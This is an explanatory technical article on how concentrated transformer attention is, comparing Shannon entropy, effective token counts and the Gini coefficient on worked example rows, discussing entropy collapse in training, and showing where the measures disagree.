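# How focused is transformer attention? Shannon entropy, the Gini coefficient and their reading across layers

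## Attention distributions and what "focused" could mean

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of items, usually pieces of text called tokens, into a sequence of vectors, which it uses to make predictions such as the next word. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models still broadly follow it. Its central operation is attention: at each position in the text, the network computes a weighted average over the positions available to it. The weights are never negative and always sum to one, but the total may fall almost entirely on one token or be spread across thousands.

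Two measures from outside machine learning describe how evenly attention weights are spread across tokens. Shannon entropy, from information theory, is high when the weights are even. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is high when a few tokens hold most of the weight. Researchers compute one or the other for every layer of a model, plot the values from first layer to last, and sometimes read the curve as evidence that attention becomes more focused in deeper layers. Whether that reading is justified depends on what the weights are and what "focused" means.

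### How a head computes its weights

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original model), and these vectors pass through a stack of layers. The main parts of each layer are an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The transformer adds the output of each part to the vector already there. So from the second layer on, the vector at position 5 combines information about token 5 with whatever the first attention step mixed in from other positions.

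The attention step runs several heads in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. Each head produces one weighted average per position. Vaswani and colleagues gave each layer eight heads so that the model could draw on different positions for different kinds of information at once. A single average would blur that information together. BERT, a 2018 language model used in many attention studies, has 12 layers of 12 heads in its base size, or 144 heads in all. Head counts still vary, and in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models with 32, 16 or 8 heads in certain layers, keeping the total parameter count the same, to find out which number works best.

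Inside a head, three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The usual gloss is that the query represents what a position is looking for, the key what a position has to offer, and the value the content it hands over. That is a metaphor for what training tends to produce, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on it. Call the position that is gathering information the query position, $i$. For every position $j$ that it can draw on, the head computes a score, the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, divided by the square root of their common length $d_k$:

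$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

A function named softmax then converts the scores into weights, and the head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l} \exp(s_{il})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The weights $a_{i1}, a_{i2}, \dots$ for one head at one query position form an attention distribution. This is also called an attention row because researchers usually stack these distributions into a matrix with one row per query position.

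Suppose a query position can attend to three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The weights therefore depend only on the differences between scores, and larger differences make the row more concentrated. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0, for example, gives weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

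This is also why the scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If the components of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. In the original model $d_k$ is 64, so undivided scores would have a standard deviation of 8, and gaps of that size between scores put nearly all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that softmax would then pass back extremely small gradients, the signals a network learns from, so they scaled the scores down. How concentrated a head's attention is therefore depends partly on this scaling, which is set independently of the text.

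### A probability distribution without a draw

Softmax exponentiates the attention scores and divides each exponential by their total. The resulting attention weights are positive and sum to one, so they form a probability distribution over a finite set of tokens. On this basis, *Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023), a study of fairness in language models, treats the weights as probabilities and computes their entropy.

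The word "probability" can mislead here, because a standard transformer uses these weights to blend value vectors and never to pick a token at random. A weight of 0.3 means that a value vector makes up 30% of the blend, not that it has a 30% chance of being chosen. Some earlier systems did sample. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), which describes a network that writes captions for images, sets out a "hard" version of attention that samples a single image location at each step and a "soft" version that is deterministic. Transformers use the soft version, which *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (2018) characterises as a network that computes an expectation directly, without sampling.

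A head can therefore interpolate between the value vectors but cannot produce an output beyond them, as *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) shows. Softmax also gives every available token a weight above zero, at least in exact arithmetic, so a head can make a token's weight negligible but cannot reduce it to zero with a finite score.

A language model also produces a probability distribution over possible next tokens, which software samples from, and readers can easily confuse it with the attention distribution. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both in Qwen3 models, a family of open language models, over 97,995 generated tokens. The spread of attention had a weak negative correlation with uncertainty about the next token (r = −0.19). A model can be unsure what comes next while attending mostly to a few tokens, or nearly certain while spreading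 its attention across the whole context.

### The causal mask

Models that generate text from left to right must not attend to later tokens during training, because those include the token they are learning to predict. A causal mask prevents this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those positions get a weight of exactly zero. Position $i$ can attend only to itself and the $i-1$ tokens before it, which makes $i$ tokens in total.

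Rows in such a model therefore have different lengths. The first token attends only to itself, so its row is a single weight of 1 whatever the scores. The second token divides its weight between two tokens, and the thousandth divides its weight among a thousand. BERT has no causal mask, so all its rows within one text are equally long. Other designs shorten the rows further. In the models of Tokui and colleagues, three out of every four layers use a sliding window of 512 tokens, and only the fourth attends to all earlier tokens. At position 10,000, a head in a windowed layer spreads its weight over 512 tokens, while a head in a full-attention layer spreads it over 10,000. Two rows can thus differ in spread simply because they cover different numbers of tokens.

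A text of 100 tokens passing through 144 heads yields 14,400 rows of attention weights. That is too many to read one by one, so it helps to summarize each row with a single number.

### Few tokens, near tokens, relevant tokens

"Focused" attention may mean that the weight goes to few tokens, to nearby tokens, or to relevant tokens. An attention row can have any one of these properties without the other two, whereas in everyday speech they go together (someone focused on a page is looking at a small, nearby area that matters to them).

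"Focused" could mean that attention falls on few tokens. We can measure this from the attention weights alone, by counting how many tokens it takes to account for, say, 90% of the total.

Near is a matter of position, and it needs a different formula. For a left-to-right model the average distance that a row spans is

$$D_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(i-j)$$

A row with all its weight on the token just before the query position has a distance of 1. If the query is the last token of a 100-token text and that weight moves to the first token, the distance becomes 99, though the row is just as concentrated. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, computed average distance and entropy for every head of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on sentences from Wikipedia. Across heads the two correlated moderately (r = 0.61), so heads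 that spread their weight widely also tended to reach further back. But the head with the longest reach, an average of 14.2 tokens in sentences averaging about 28, also had one of the lowest entropies. It concentrated on individual words in repeated phrases, which often occurred far apart.

Newer models also show that concentrated attention need not be local. Li and colleagues examined where attention went for the fifth of generated tokens with the lowest attention entropy. These tokens needed fewer positions than the high-entropy ones to accumulate a given share of the weight, but the positions could be nearby or distant, and on one version of the measure they were slightly further away on average. For this reason, *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (Santiago Toledo and Martínez, 2026) reports both distance and entropy for models that process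 images. A head with a short average distance might attend to one neighbouring patch of the image or average over a dozen, and a head with low entropy might attend to a neighbouring patch or to one in the opposite corner. The paper's main experiment also shows why people confuse locality with concentration, since changing the training recipe made the early layers both more local and more concentrated.

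Relevance is the hardest of the three to establish, because it can't be read from the attention row alone and needs an outside standard. One such standard is grammar. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) tested each BERT head as a parser, taking the token with the largest weight as the head's prediction and leaving out the special marker tokens that BERT adds to its input. One head in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs 86.8% of the time, against 40.0% for the best rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. By that standard, the attention from direct objects is relevant. But when the query token isn't a noun, the same head mostly attends to a marker that separates two passages of text and has almost no content. Attention can be concentrated in both cases, but it links grammatically related words only in the first.

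Researchers can also judge focus by using a planted answer. They hide a fact (the "needle") in a long text, ask about it, and measure how much attention weight the needle's tokens get. *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) reports four quantities separately for a pool of language models: the entropy, the share of attention on the 100 tokens immediately before the current one, the share on the first 100 tokens of the visible context, and the share on the needle.

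Tokui and colleagues are blunt about the gap between few and relevant: lower entropy, they write, "does not establish whether the attended positions are relevant". Their own models give some support. At 0.6 billion parameters, models with heads of dimension 256 and 512 ended up with similar average entropies, but scored 35.5 and 41.2 out of 100 on RULER, a benchmark made up largely of retrieving planted facts from long texts. (The evidence is not strong. Each score is a mean over three training runs, with standard deviations of 3.6 and 5.9 points, so the gap could be partly noise.)

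Entropy and the Gini coefficient measure how concentrated a row of attention weights is, regardless of which tokens hold the weight. Shuffling a row so that the largest weight moves from the answer to a comma, or from the previous word to the first word of the document, changes neither value. This is appropriate for measuring concentration, but a claim that a model attends to nearby context or picks out the information it needs requires other evidence as well.

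### Four example rows

Four invented rows make the measures easier to compare. In each row, the query position is the hundredth token of a text, so 100 tokens are visible.

| Row | Weights | What the head outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.01 on every token | The plain average of all 100 value vectors |
| Single-token | 1 on one token, 0 on the other 99 | A copy of one value vector |
| Ten-token | 0.1 on each of ten tokens, 0 on the other 90 | The plain average of ten value vectors |
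| Sink | 0.70 on the first token, about 0.003 on each of the other 99 | 70% the first value vector, 30% the plain average of the rest |

The zeros are idealised, since softmax weights approach zero but never reach it. Still, three of the rows have fairly close counterparts in real models. Vig and Belinkov show a head in GPT-2's lowest layer that spreads its weight roughly evenly over all previous tokens, and another, in layer 4, that puts most of its weight on the token just before. The sink row represents an attention sink, a token of little content, often the first, that draws a large share of the weight. The 0.70 in that row is not extreme, since in GPT-2 the first token of a sentence received 57% of all attention on average, and over 97% in some heads.

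The ten-token row is the most artificial of the four and the least specific, since its ten tokens could be the ten most recent, ten scattered mentions of one name, or ten commas. The sink row is awkward for a different reason, because it puts 70% of its weight on one token and spreads the other 30% evenly over the rest.

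## Shannon entropy of an attention distribution

The ten-token row and the sink row are hard to rank by eye. Shannon entropy, which takes its name from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, ranks them with a formula. For a row with weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$,

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \ln a_j$$

Each token adds its weight $a_j$ times $-\ln a_j$ to the entropy. The factor $-\ln a_j$ is 0 for a weight of 1 and grows as the weight shrinks, reaching 2.30 at a weight of 0.1 and 4.61 at 0.01. Entropy is therefore the average of $-\ln a_j$ over the row, weighted by $a_j$. Since $\ln 0$ is undefined, we define $0 \ln 0$ as 0, the limit of $x \ln x$ as $x$ approaches 0 from above, so a token with zero weight adds nothing.

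If one token holds all the weight, its term is $1 \times \ln 1 = 0$, every other term is 0 by the convention, and the entropy is 0. This is the minimum, because no term is negative. In a uniform row, each of the $n$ tokens contributes $\frac{1}{n} \ln n$, so the entropy is $\ln n$, the maximum. Moving a tiny amount of weight from a token with weight $a$ to a lighter token with weight $b$ raises the entropy at the rate $\ln(a/b)$, which is positive because $a > b$. The entropy of any unequal row can therefore be increased, so only the uniform row reaches the maximum.

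The natural logarithm gives entropy in nats, and the base-2 logarithm gives it in bits. The choice only rescales the value. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the same row may have an entropy of 2.3 in a paper that uses nats and 3.3 in one that uses bits.

| Row | Entropy (nats) | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of tokens | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.61 | 6.64 | 100 | 1 |
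| Single-token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten-token | 2.30 | 3.32 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Sink | 1.99 | 2.87 | about 7.3 | 0.43 |

The uniform and ten-token values are $\ln 100$ and $\ln 10$. The sink row's entropy can be computed by splitting the tokens into two groups, the first token and the other 99. The row's entropy equals the entropy of the split plus the entropy inside each group, weighted by that group's share of the attention. The 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.61. The first group has zero entropy because it contains only one token. The other group has an entropy of $\ln 99 = 4.60$ and contributes $0.3 \times 4.60 = 1.38$, so the total is $0.61 + 1.38 = 1.99$.

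By this measure, the sink row is more concentrated than the ten-token row. But this result depends heavily on the first token. If we remove it and rescale the other weights to sum to one, the row becomes uniform, with an entropy of 4.60. Real models show a milder version of this effect. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that LLaMA-8B, an open language model, has an average attention entropy of 1.21 with the first token included and 2.61 without it.

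### Effective numbers and normalised values

The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret than a figure in nats because it is a count of tokens. A row that shares its weight equally among $k$ tokens has entropy $\ln k$, so $e^H$ is the number of equally weighted tokens that would produce the same entropy. For example, 1.99 nats corresponds to about 7.3 equally weighted tokens. Ecologists use the same conversion to compute an effective number of species, and language modellers use it to compute perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text.

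The effective number needn't correspond to a distinct group of tokens. The sink row has one dominant token and 99 negligible ones, but its effective number is 7.3 because entropy combines the contributions of all 100 tokens into a single value.

Normalised entropy deals with a different problem, the length of the row. A head that spreads its weight evenly has an entropy of 2.30 nats when it can see 10 tokens and 6.91 when it can see 1,000, although its behaviour is the same. Dividing by $\ln n$, the maximum for $n$ visible tokens, gives 1 in both cases. Li and colleagues divide in this way to remove the growth that comes from a lengthening context, and *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) does the same for GPT-2, dividing the entropy at position $i$ by $\ln i$. (The first position drops out, because there both the entropy and its maximum are 0.)

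However, normalised entropy can change with the length of the text even when a head's attention doesn't. If a head always attends equally to exactly ten tokens, its normalised entropy is 0.50 with 100 tokens visible and 0.25 with 10,000. The head appears to become more focused as the text grows, although it still averages ten tokens and its effective number stays at 10. The effective number is better for measuring how many tokens a head draws on, and normalised entropy is better for measuring what fraction of the available range it uses. A normalised entropy of 0.5 corresponds to the square root of the number of visible tokens, not half of them, so it means 10 out of 100 or 100 out of 10,000.

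### Uncertainty about what?

Textbooks describe entropy as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose someone draws one token at random, using the attention weights as probabilities, and an observer who knows the weights has to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Entropy measures how uncertain the observer is before the first question. In bits, it is close to the average number of questions the observer needs with an efficient strategy, which is zero for the single-token row and six or seven for the uniform row. A standard transformer never makes such a draw, so this entropy does not measure uncertainty in the model itself.

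The entropy of an attention distribution does not measure the model's uncertainty about the next word. A head that puts all its weight on the preceding word has an entropy of 0, but if that word is "the", almost any noun could follow. The prediction depends on the contents of the value vectors, all the other heads and the feed-forward networks, none of which appear in that head's attention weights.

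Li and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between the two quantities, which fits this. It accounts for less than 4% of the variance. Uncertainty about the next token was slightly higher where attention was more concentrated, the opposite of what one would expect if concentrated attention meant confidence. The two kinds of entropy also pick out tokens that affect training quite differently. Li and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and restricted the updates to chosen tokens. When they used only the fifth of tokens with the highest attention entropy, five of eight runs collapsed and the average score was 22.1. When they used only tokens with high next-token uncertainty, the average was 34.4, the same as with all tokens.

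### The spread of the scores sets the entropy

The differences between scores determine the entropy, just as they determine the weights. Stretching or shrinking them in the earlier three-token example shows by how much:

| Scores | Weights | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.02 | 2.77 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 | 2.30 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 | 1.55 |
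| 8, 4, 0 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.0003 | 0.09 | 1.10 |

The tokens rank in the same order in every line. Only the scale differs, and this is enough to change the row from nearly uniform to concentrated almost entirely on one token.

Researchers often express the scale as a temperature $\tau$ that divides every score before the softmax. A temperature below 1 stretches the differences, and one above 1 shrinks them. With $a_j = e^{s_j/\tau}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum that makes the weights add up to one, $\ln a_j$ equals $s_j/\tau - \ln Z$. Putting this into the definition gives

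$$H = \ln Z - \frac{\bar{s}}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{dH}{d\tau} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_a(s)}{\tau^3}$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\mathrm{Var}_a(s)$ are the mean and variance of the scores, weighted by the attention weights. *Jeva* (2026) derives the second formula. A variance is never negative, so for fixed scores, raising the temperature can never lower the entropy. For the scores 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 1 the variance is 0.42, so raising the temperature to 1.1 adds roughly 0.04 nats. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is a temperature too.

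*Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) shows that when the scores are close together, the entropy is approximately $\ln n - v/2$, where $v$ is the ordinary, unweighted variance of the scores. For scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 this gives 1.02, which is correct to two decimals. For scores of 4, 2 and 0 it gives −0.23, but entropy can't be negative, so the rule is only accurate when the attention distribution is close to uniform.

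Concentration also depends on the number of tokens. In the sink row, the first token has 231 times the weight of any other token, which requires a score higher by $\ln 231 = 5.44$. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the same lead would give the first token only 2.3% of the weight, because the exponentials of the other 9,999 scores add up. To stay equally concentrated over a longer context, a head needs larger gaps between its scores.

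### Entropy collapse

The architecture doesn't stop the scores from growing as training enlarges the query and key matrices. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the scores grow too fast by tracking attention entropy during training, averaged over heads, positions and examples, in models for images, translation, speech and text. Very low entropy tended to accompany unstable training, in which the loss oscillates or the run diverges and never recovers. When they doubled the default learning rate of a well-tuned image model, the entropy of all its attention layers fell to nearly zero and the training diverged. They called this pathologically low entropy "entropy collapse".

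Their theorem gives a floor for the entropy in terms of the size of the matrices. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Let $\sigma$ be the spectral norm of the combined query and key matrices, $W_K W_Q^\top$, multiplied by that of $XX^\top$, where $X$ holds the input vectors. This product limits how large the scores in a row can be. For $T$ tokens,

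$$H \ge \ln\bigl(1 + (T-1)\beta\bigr) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\beta}{1 + (T-1)\beta}, \qquad \beta = \exp\left(-\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{T-1}}\right)$$

The proof minimizes entropy over rows of scores within the limit $\sigma$. The minimum occurs when one score is high and all the others are equal, as in the sink row. In that case $\beta$ is the ratio of a small weight to the large one, and some inputs reach the lower bound. With 100 tokens, the bound is 4.53 nats at $\sigma = 2$, 2.48 at $\sigma = 5$ and 0.05 at $\sigma = 10$. For large $\sigma$ it shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sigma e^{-\sigma}$, so fairly modest growth in the matrices makes near-total concentration possible but doesn't guarantee it. If all the keys were identical, for example, the row would be uniform however large the matrices were.

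It is harder to say whether the collapse causes the instability. Zhai and colleagues tried to test this by inducing a collapse in an image model that was training normally. At a chosen epoch (one pass through the training images), they cut the temperature to a tenth, which multiplies every score by ten. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, entropy in the first layer dropped sharply and training became unstable. At epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, though with lower final accuracy. These results suggest that the collapse contributes to the instability, but changing the temperature also changes the gradients that flow back through the scores, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. Zhai and colleagues list the causal question as unresolved.

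Their remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix $W$ by

$$\widehat{W} = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\,W$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is the matrix's spectral norm and $\gamma$ is a single learned number that starts at 1. The spectral norm of the new matrix is then $\gamma$ itself. The reason for the change lies in the optimiser. With adaptive methods such as Adam, the usual choice for transformers, one update can enlarge the norm by an amount that grows with the width of the matrix, so wide matrices can grow very quickly. An update to the single number $\gamma$ has no such dependence on width. The model can still represent everything it could before.

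In a test of eight training configurations for an image model, seven baseline runs diverged, while all eight runs with σReparam converged, with an average accuracy of 81.4%. For translation models with 100 encoder and 100 decoder layers using a scheme named DeepNorm, two of three baseline runs diverged and none did with σReparam. However, the one successful baseline run translated better than the σReparam runs (29.2 against 28.0 on BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations), and σReparam failed to stabilise a plainer 100-layer design. On images, limiting the spectral norm without the learned factor $\gamma$ kept training stable but gave an accuracy of only 69.8%, against 82.2% with $\gamma$.

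Entropy also falls in stable training. In the stable image runs with σReparam it fell steadily throughout, but more smoothly and from a higher level. *Learning Less Is More* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when and where the fall occurs in language models with 270 million parameters. In a GPT-style model, attention in the upper half became sharp when training was only 3% complete, before the lower layers had settled. Slowing the early learning of just the upper layers' query and key matrices delayed this to 20% of training and improved final perplexity from 26.80 to 26.30 (lower is better). Halving the learning rate of the whole model raised perplexity to 31.42, so the gain didn't come from slower learning in general. In a model built like Meta's LLaMA, whose feed-forward networks multiply two signals together, upper-layer entropy was higher at the same early point, and the same treatment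 improved perplexity by only 0.02. The harm done by early concentration therefore depends on the architecture.

Other researchers have controlled entropy directly. *TQL* (2026) uses a learned temperature to steer attention entropy towards a target while training transformers to estimate the value of actions in reinforcement learning. However, *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes a modified attention mechanism that improves performance without changing the low entropy of some layers, so low entropy isn't always what limits a model's performance.

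### Why training may favour low entropy anyway

Collapse is an extreme case of attention concentrating. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) argue in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* that gradient descent partly explains why attention concentrates at all when a spread-out row could produce the same output. Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its error.

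They study a stripped-down model of one attention row, in which the scores $s_j$ and the value vectors $v_j$ are free parameters and the output is the weighted sum $\sum_j a_j v_j$. The loss is logistic, the kind used for classification, and it falls as the output points further along a fixed target direction $b$. Any distribution of weights could achieve this with suitable value vectors. Write $u_j$ for the dot product of $v_j$ with $b$, which measures how useful token $j$'s value vector is, and $\bar{u}$ for the weighted average of these. In the limit of infinitely small steps, known as gradient flow, the parameters change as

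$$\frac{ds_j}{dt} = \gamma\, a_j\,(u_j - \bar{u}), \qquad \frac{du_j}{dt} = \gamma\, \lVert b \rVert^2 a_j$$

where $\gamma$ is now a positive factor that shrinks as the loss falls. A token's score rises if its value vector is more useful than average, which increases its weight. A larger weight makes its value vector improve faster, which puts it further above average. The advantage feeds on itself.

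Varre and colleagues assume that the row starts out uniform and that no two value vectors start out equally useful. They prove that the ranking of the tokens never changes, that the gaps in usefulness keep growing, and that the attention weight converges entirely on the token whose value vector was best aligned at the start. Entropy therefore goes to 0, even though the problem doesn't require it to.

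The theorem covers a narrow case, and training may take a very long time to approach its limit. The guaranteed decline in the other tokens' weights depends on the logarithm of training time divided by the number of tokens, which is extremely slow, though the actual decline can be faster. If the loss is squared error instead of logistic, the value vectors start at zero and the scores start out unequal, then the total push is finite, and the row becomes more concentrated but generally does not converge to a single token. The proofs also assume that the gradient stays aligned with the target direction. They leave out the noise and adaptive steps of practical training, and they treat each score as a free parameter, whereas all the scores of a transformer head come from shared matrices.

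The experiments provide some evidence that the tendency survives outside the simplified model. Varre and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter language models with matched training, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, which scores each token separately and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. A head's top-scoring token typically took a much larger share of the total weight in the softmax model. This agrees with their analysis, which attributes the concentration to each token's competition with the average, since sigmoid attention has no such competition.

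They also built a small classification task in which every input token reveals the correct label, so the model could classify correctly whether a head attended to any one token or to all of them equally. They expected softmax attention to concentrate on a few tokens anyway, and tested this by changing a single token in the input. In a model with one layer and one head, this often reversed the prediction. The model became less sensitive to the change as they added heads and layers, because different heads had concentrated on different tokens. A head in such a model can have low entropy even though the tokens it attends to are no more informative than the others.

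## The Gini coefficient, and where it disagrees with entropy

We can apply the Gini coefficient to attention by treating the visible tokens as a population and their weights as incomes. The coefficient is 0 when all tokens have the same weight and close to 1 when one token out of many has all the weight, so it rises with concentration, whereas entropy falls.

### From the Lorenz curve to a formula

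To draw the Lorenz curve of a row, we sort its weights from lightest to heaviest, $a_{(1)} \le a_{(2)} \le \dots \le a_{(n)}$, and add them up in that order. The curve plots this running total against the fraction of tokens counted so far, so it runs from 0 to 1 on both axes. In a uniform row, the lightest 30% of tokens hold 30% of the weight, and the curve is a straight diagonal. In any other row, the lighter tokens hold less than their proportional share, so the curve lies below the diagonal. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve.

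The area under the curve consists of $n$ strips, each $1/n$ wide. The $k$-th lightest token adds half its weight to the average height of its own strip and its full weight to each of the $n-k$ strips after it. Adding everything up gives

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} a_{(k)}\,\frac{n-k+\frac12}{n} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{2k-n-1}{n}\,a_{(k)}$$

Hurley and Rickard (2008) use the left-hand version in the preprint *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, which compares fifteen ways to measure how far a few numbers in a list dominate the rest. The right-hand version follows because the weights sum to one, and it makes the maximum easy to find. It is a weighted average of the multipliers $(2k-n-1)/n$, which grow with rank $k$. The average can't exceed the largest multiplier, which is $(n-1)/n = 1 - 1/n$ at $k = n$, and it reaches this maximum when the heaviest token has all the weight.

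For the row with scores 2, 1 and 0, the middle token's multiplier is 0 and the coefficient is $\frac{2}{3}(0.665 - 0.090) = 0.38$, out of a possible 0.67. The maximum matters most for short rows. The first token of a left-to-right model attends only to itself, so its Gini coefficient is 0, the value for perfectly even attention, and its entropy is also 0, the value for perfectly concentrated attention.

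The four example rows, each with 100 visible tokens, come out as follows:

| Row | Gini | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 4.61 |
| Single-token | 0.99 | 0 |
| Ten-token | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| Sink | 0.69 | 1.99 |

When $m$ of $n$ tokens share the weight equally, the Gini coefficient is $1 - m/n$, which gives 0.90 for the ten-token row. When one token has weight $p$ and the others share the rest equally, the coefficient is $p - 1/n$, which gives 0.69 for the sink row.

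### Why the ranking reverses

By entropy the sink row is more focused than the ten-token row, but by Gini it is less focused. Both calculations are correct.

One way to see where the difference comes from is to rewrite the Gini coefficient as a sum over pairs of tokens:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i<j} |a_i - a_j|$$

A row of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs. In the sink row, only the 99 pairs that include the first token differ in weight, each by about 0.697, for a total of 69. In the ten-token row, 900 pairs differ by 0.1 each, for a total of 90, so the many small differences add up to more than the sink row's fewer large ones.

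Small changes to the sink row show the same thing. Moving 0.01 of the weight from the first token to the second raises entropy from 1.99 to 2.03 but barely changes the Gini coefficient, which falls from 0.6900 to 0.6898. If the 99 lighter tokens share the same 0.01 equally, entropy rises by a similar amount, to 2.04, but the Gini coefficient falls to 0.68, a drop fifty times as large. This is because the effect of a small transfer on entropy depends on the ratio between the two weights, while its effect on the Gini coefficient depends on how many ranks separate the two tokens.

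Moving weight from a heavier token to a lighter one, without making the lighter one overtake it, always raises entropy and lowers the Gini coefficient. This limits where the two measures can disagree. Suppose that rows A and B have the same number of tokens but different sorted weights, and that A's Lorenz curve never rises above B's. Both measures must then rate A as more concentrated, because a series of such transfers can turn A into B. At some rank A has more weight than B, and at a lighter rank it has less. Moving weight from the first rank to the second until one of them matches B leaves fewer ranks that differ, so at most $n-1$ well-chosen transfers are needed.

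So the measures can disagree only about rows whose Lorenz curves cross. The lightest 90 tokens hold none of the weight in the ten-token row and 27% in the sink row, but the lightest 99 hold 90% in the ten-token row and 30% in the sink row. The curves therefore cross, at about 93% of the tokens.

When the curves cross, the two measures can disagree, but they don't have to. If the sink's share were 0.95, the curves would still cross, but both measures would rate the sink row as more concentrated (0.43 nats, Gini 0.94). For a 100-token row of this shape, the measures disagree about whether it is more concentrated than the ten-token row when the sink holds between about 0.64 and 0.91 of the weight. Attention sinks in real models can reach that range, so the disagreement can occur in practice.

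The Gini coefficient is more useful for checking whether a head ignores most of the text, and entropy is more useful for checking whether a handful of tokens dominate. The Gini coefficient depends on the sink as heavily as entropy does. Without the first token, the sink row's Gini coefficient drops from 0.69 to 0.

### Six criteria for a measure of concentration

Researchers who choose the Gini coefficient often cite Hurley and Rickard. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, for example, did so when they measured whether an explanation of a network's output rests on few input features. The comparison behind that choice uses six criteria. Four come from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on inequality, which explains the names:

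| Criterion | What should happen to measured concentration | Gini | Entropy | Normalised entropy | Effective number ÷ visible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | It falls when weight moves from a heavier to a lighter token and the heavier one stays heavier | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scaling | It stays the same when every weight grows by the same factor | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide | It falls when every weight grows by the same amount, unless all are equal | yes | yes | yes | yes |
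| Cloning | It stays the same when an identical copy joins the row | yes | no | no | yes |
| Bill Gates | It rises when one weight that is already large enough keeps growing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Babies | It rises when tokens with zero weight join the row | yes | no | yes | yes |

The Gini column comes from Hurley and Rickard. The other three follow from the definitions if we count low entropy as high concentration and rescale the weights to sum to one after each change. Normalised entropy has a trivial exception under Babies, because a single-token row is already at 0 and can't go lower. Of the fifteen measures in the preprint, only the Gini coefficient passes all six tests.

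In the preprint, Shannon entropy fails every criterion, a much worse result than in the table above, but this isn't evidence against the entropy of attention weights. Hurley and Rickard compute entropy differently from attention researchers, first squaring each number and dividing by the sum of the squares. Their printed formula also gives higher values to more even lists, although they intend higher values to mean more concentrated ones. This alone explains why it fails their Robin Hood example, which compares the lists 0, 1, 3, 5 and 0, 2, 3, 4. With the sign reversed, the formula ranks the two correctly. The reported failure on Scaling is inconsistent with the printed formula, because dividing by the sum of the squares cancels any common factor.

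The last column of the table shows that a simple adjustment to entropy passes all six tests, as the Gini coefficient does. The adjustment divides the effective number of tokens, $e^H$, by the number of visible tokens, which gives the fraction of the row that a head effectively uses. Cloning doubles both numbers and leaves the fraction unchanged, while adding an unattended token increases only the denominator and lowers the fraction. Hurley and Rickard did not include this measure among their fifteen.

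This fraction is 0.10 for the ten-token row and 0.073 for the sink row, so the sink row is more concentrated by this measure, as it is by plain entropy. The criteria rule out badly behaved measures, but two measures can satisfy all of them and still rank these rows in opposite orders, so the criteria don't determine which row is more focused.

### Rows of different length

The Cloning and Babies criteria both concern the number of tokens, so they matter more than the others when contexts differ in length. Two changes to the sink row show their effect. The first splits every token into two, each with half the original weight, as might happen if a tokenizer cut the same text more finely. The second adds 100 tokens that receive no attention.

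| Measure | Sink row, 100 tokens | Every token split in two | 100 unattended tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 1.99 | 2.68 | 1.99 |
| Gini | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Effective number | 7.3 | 14.6 | 7.3 |
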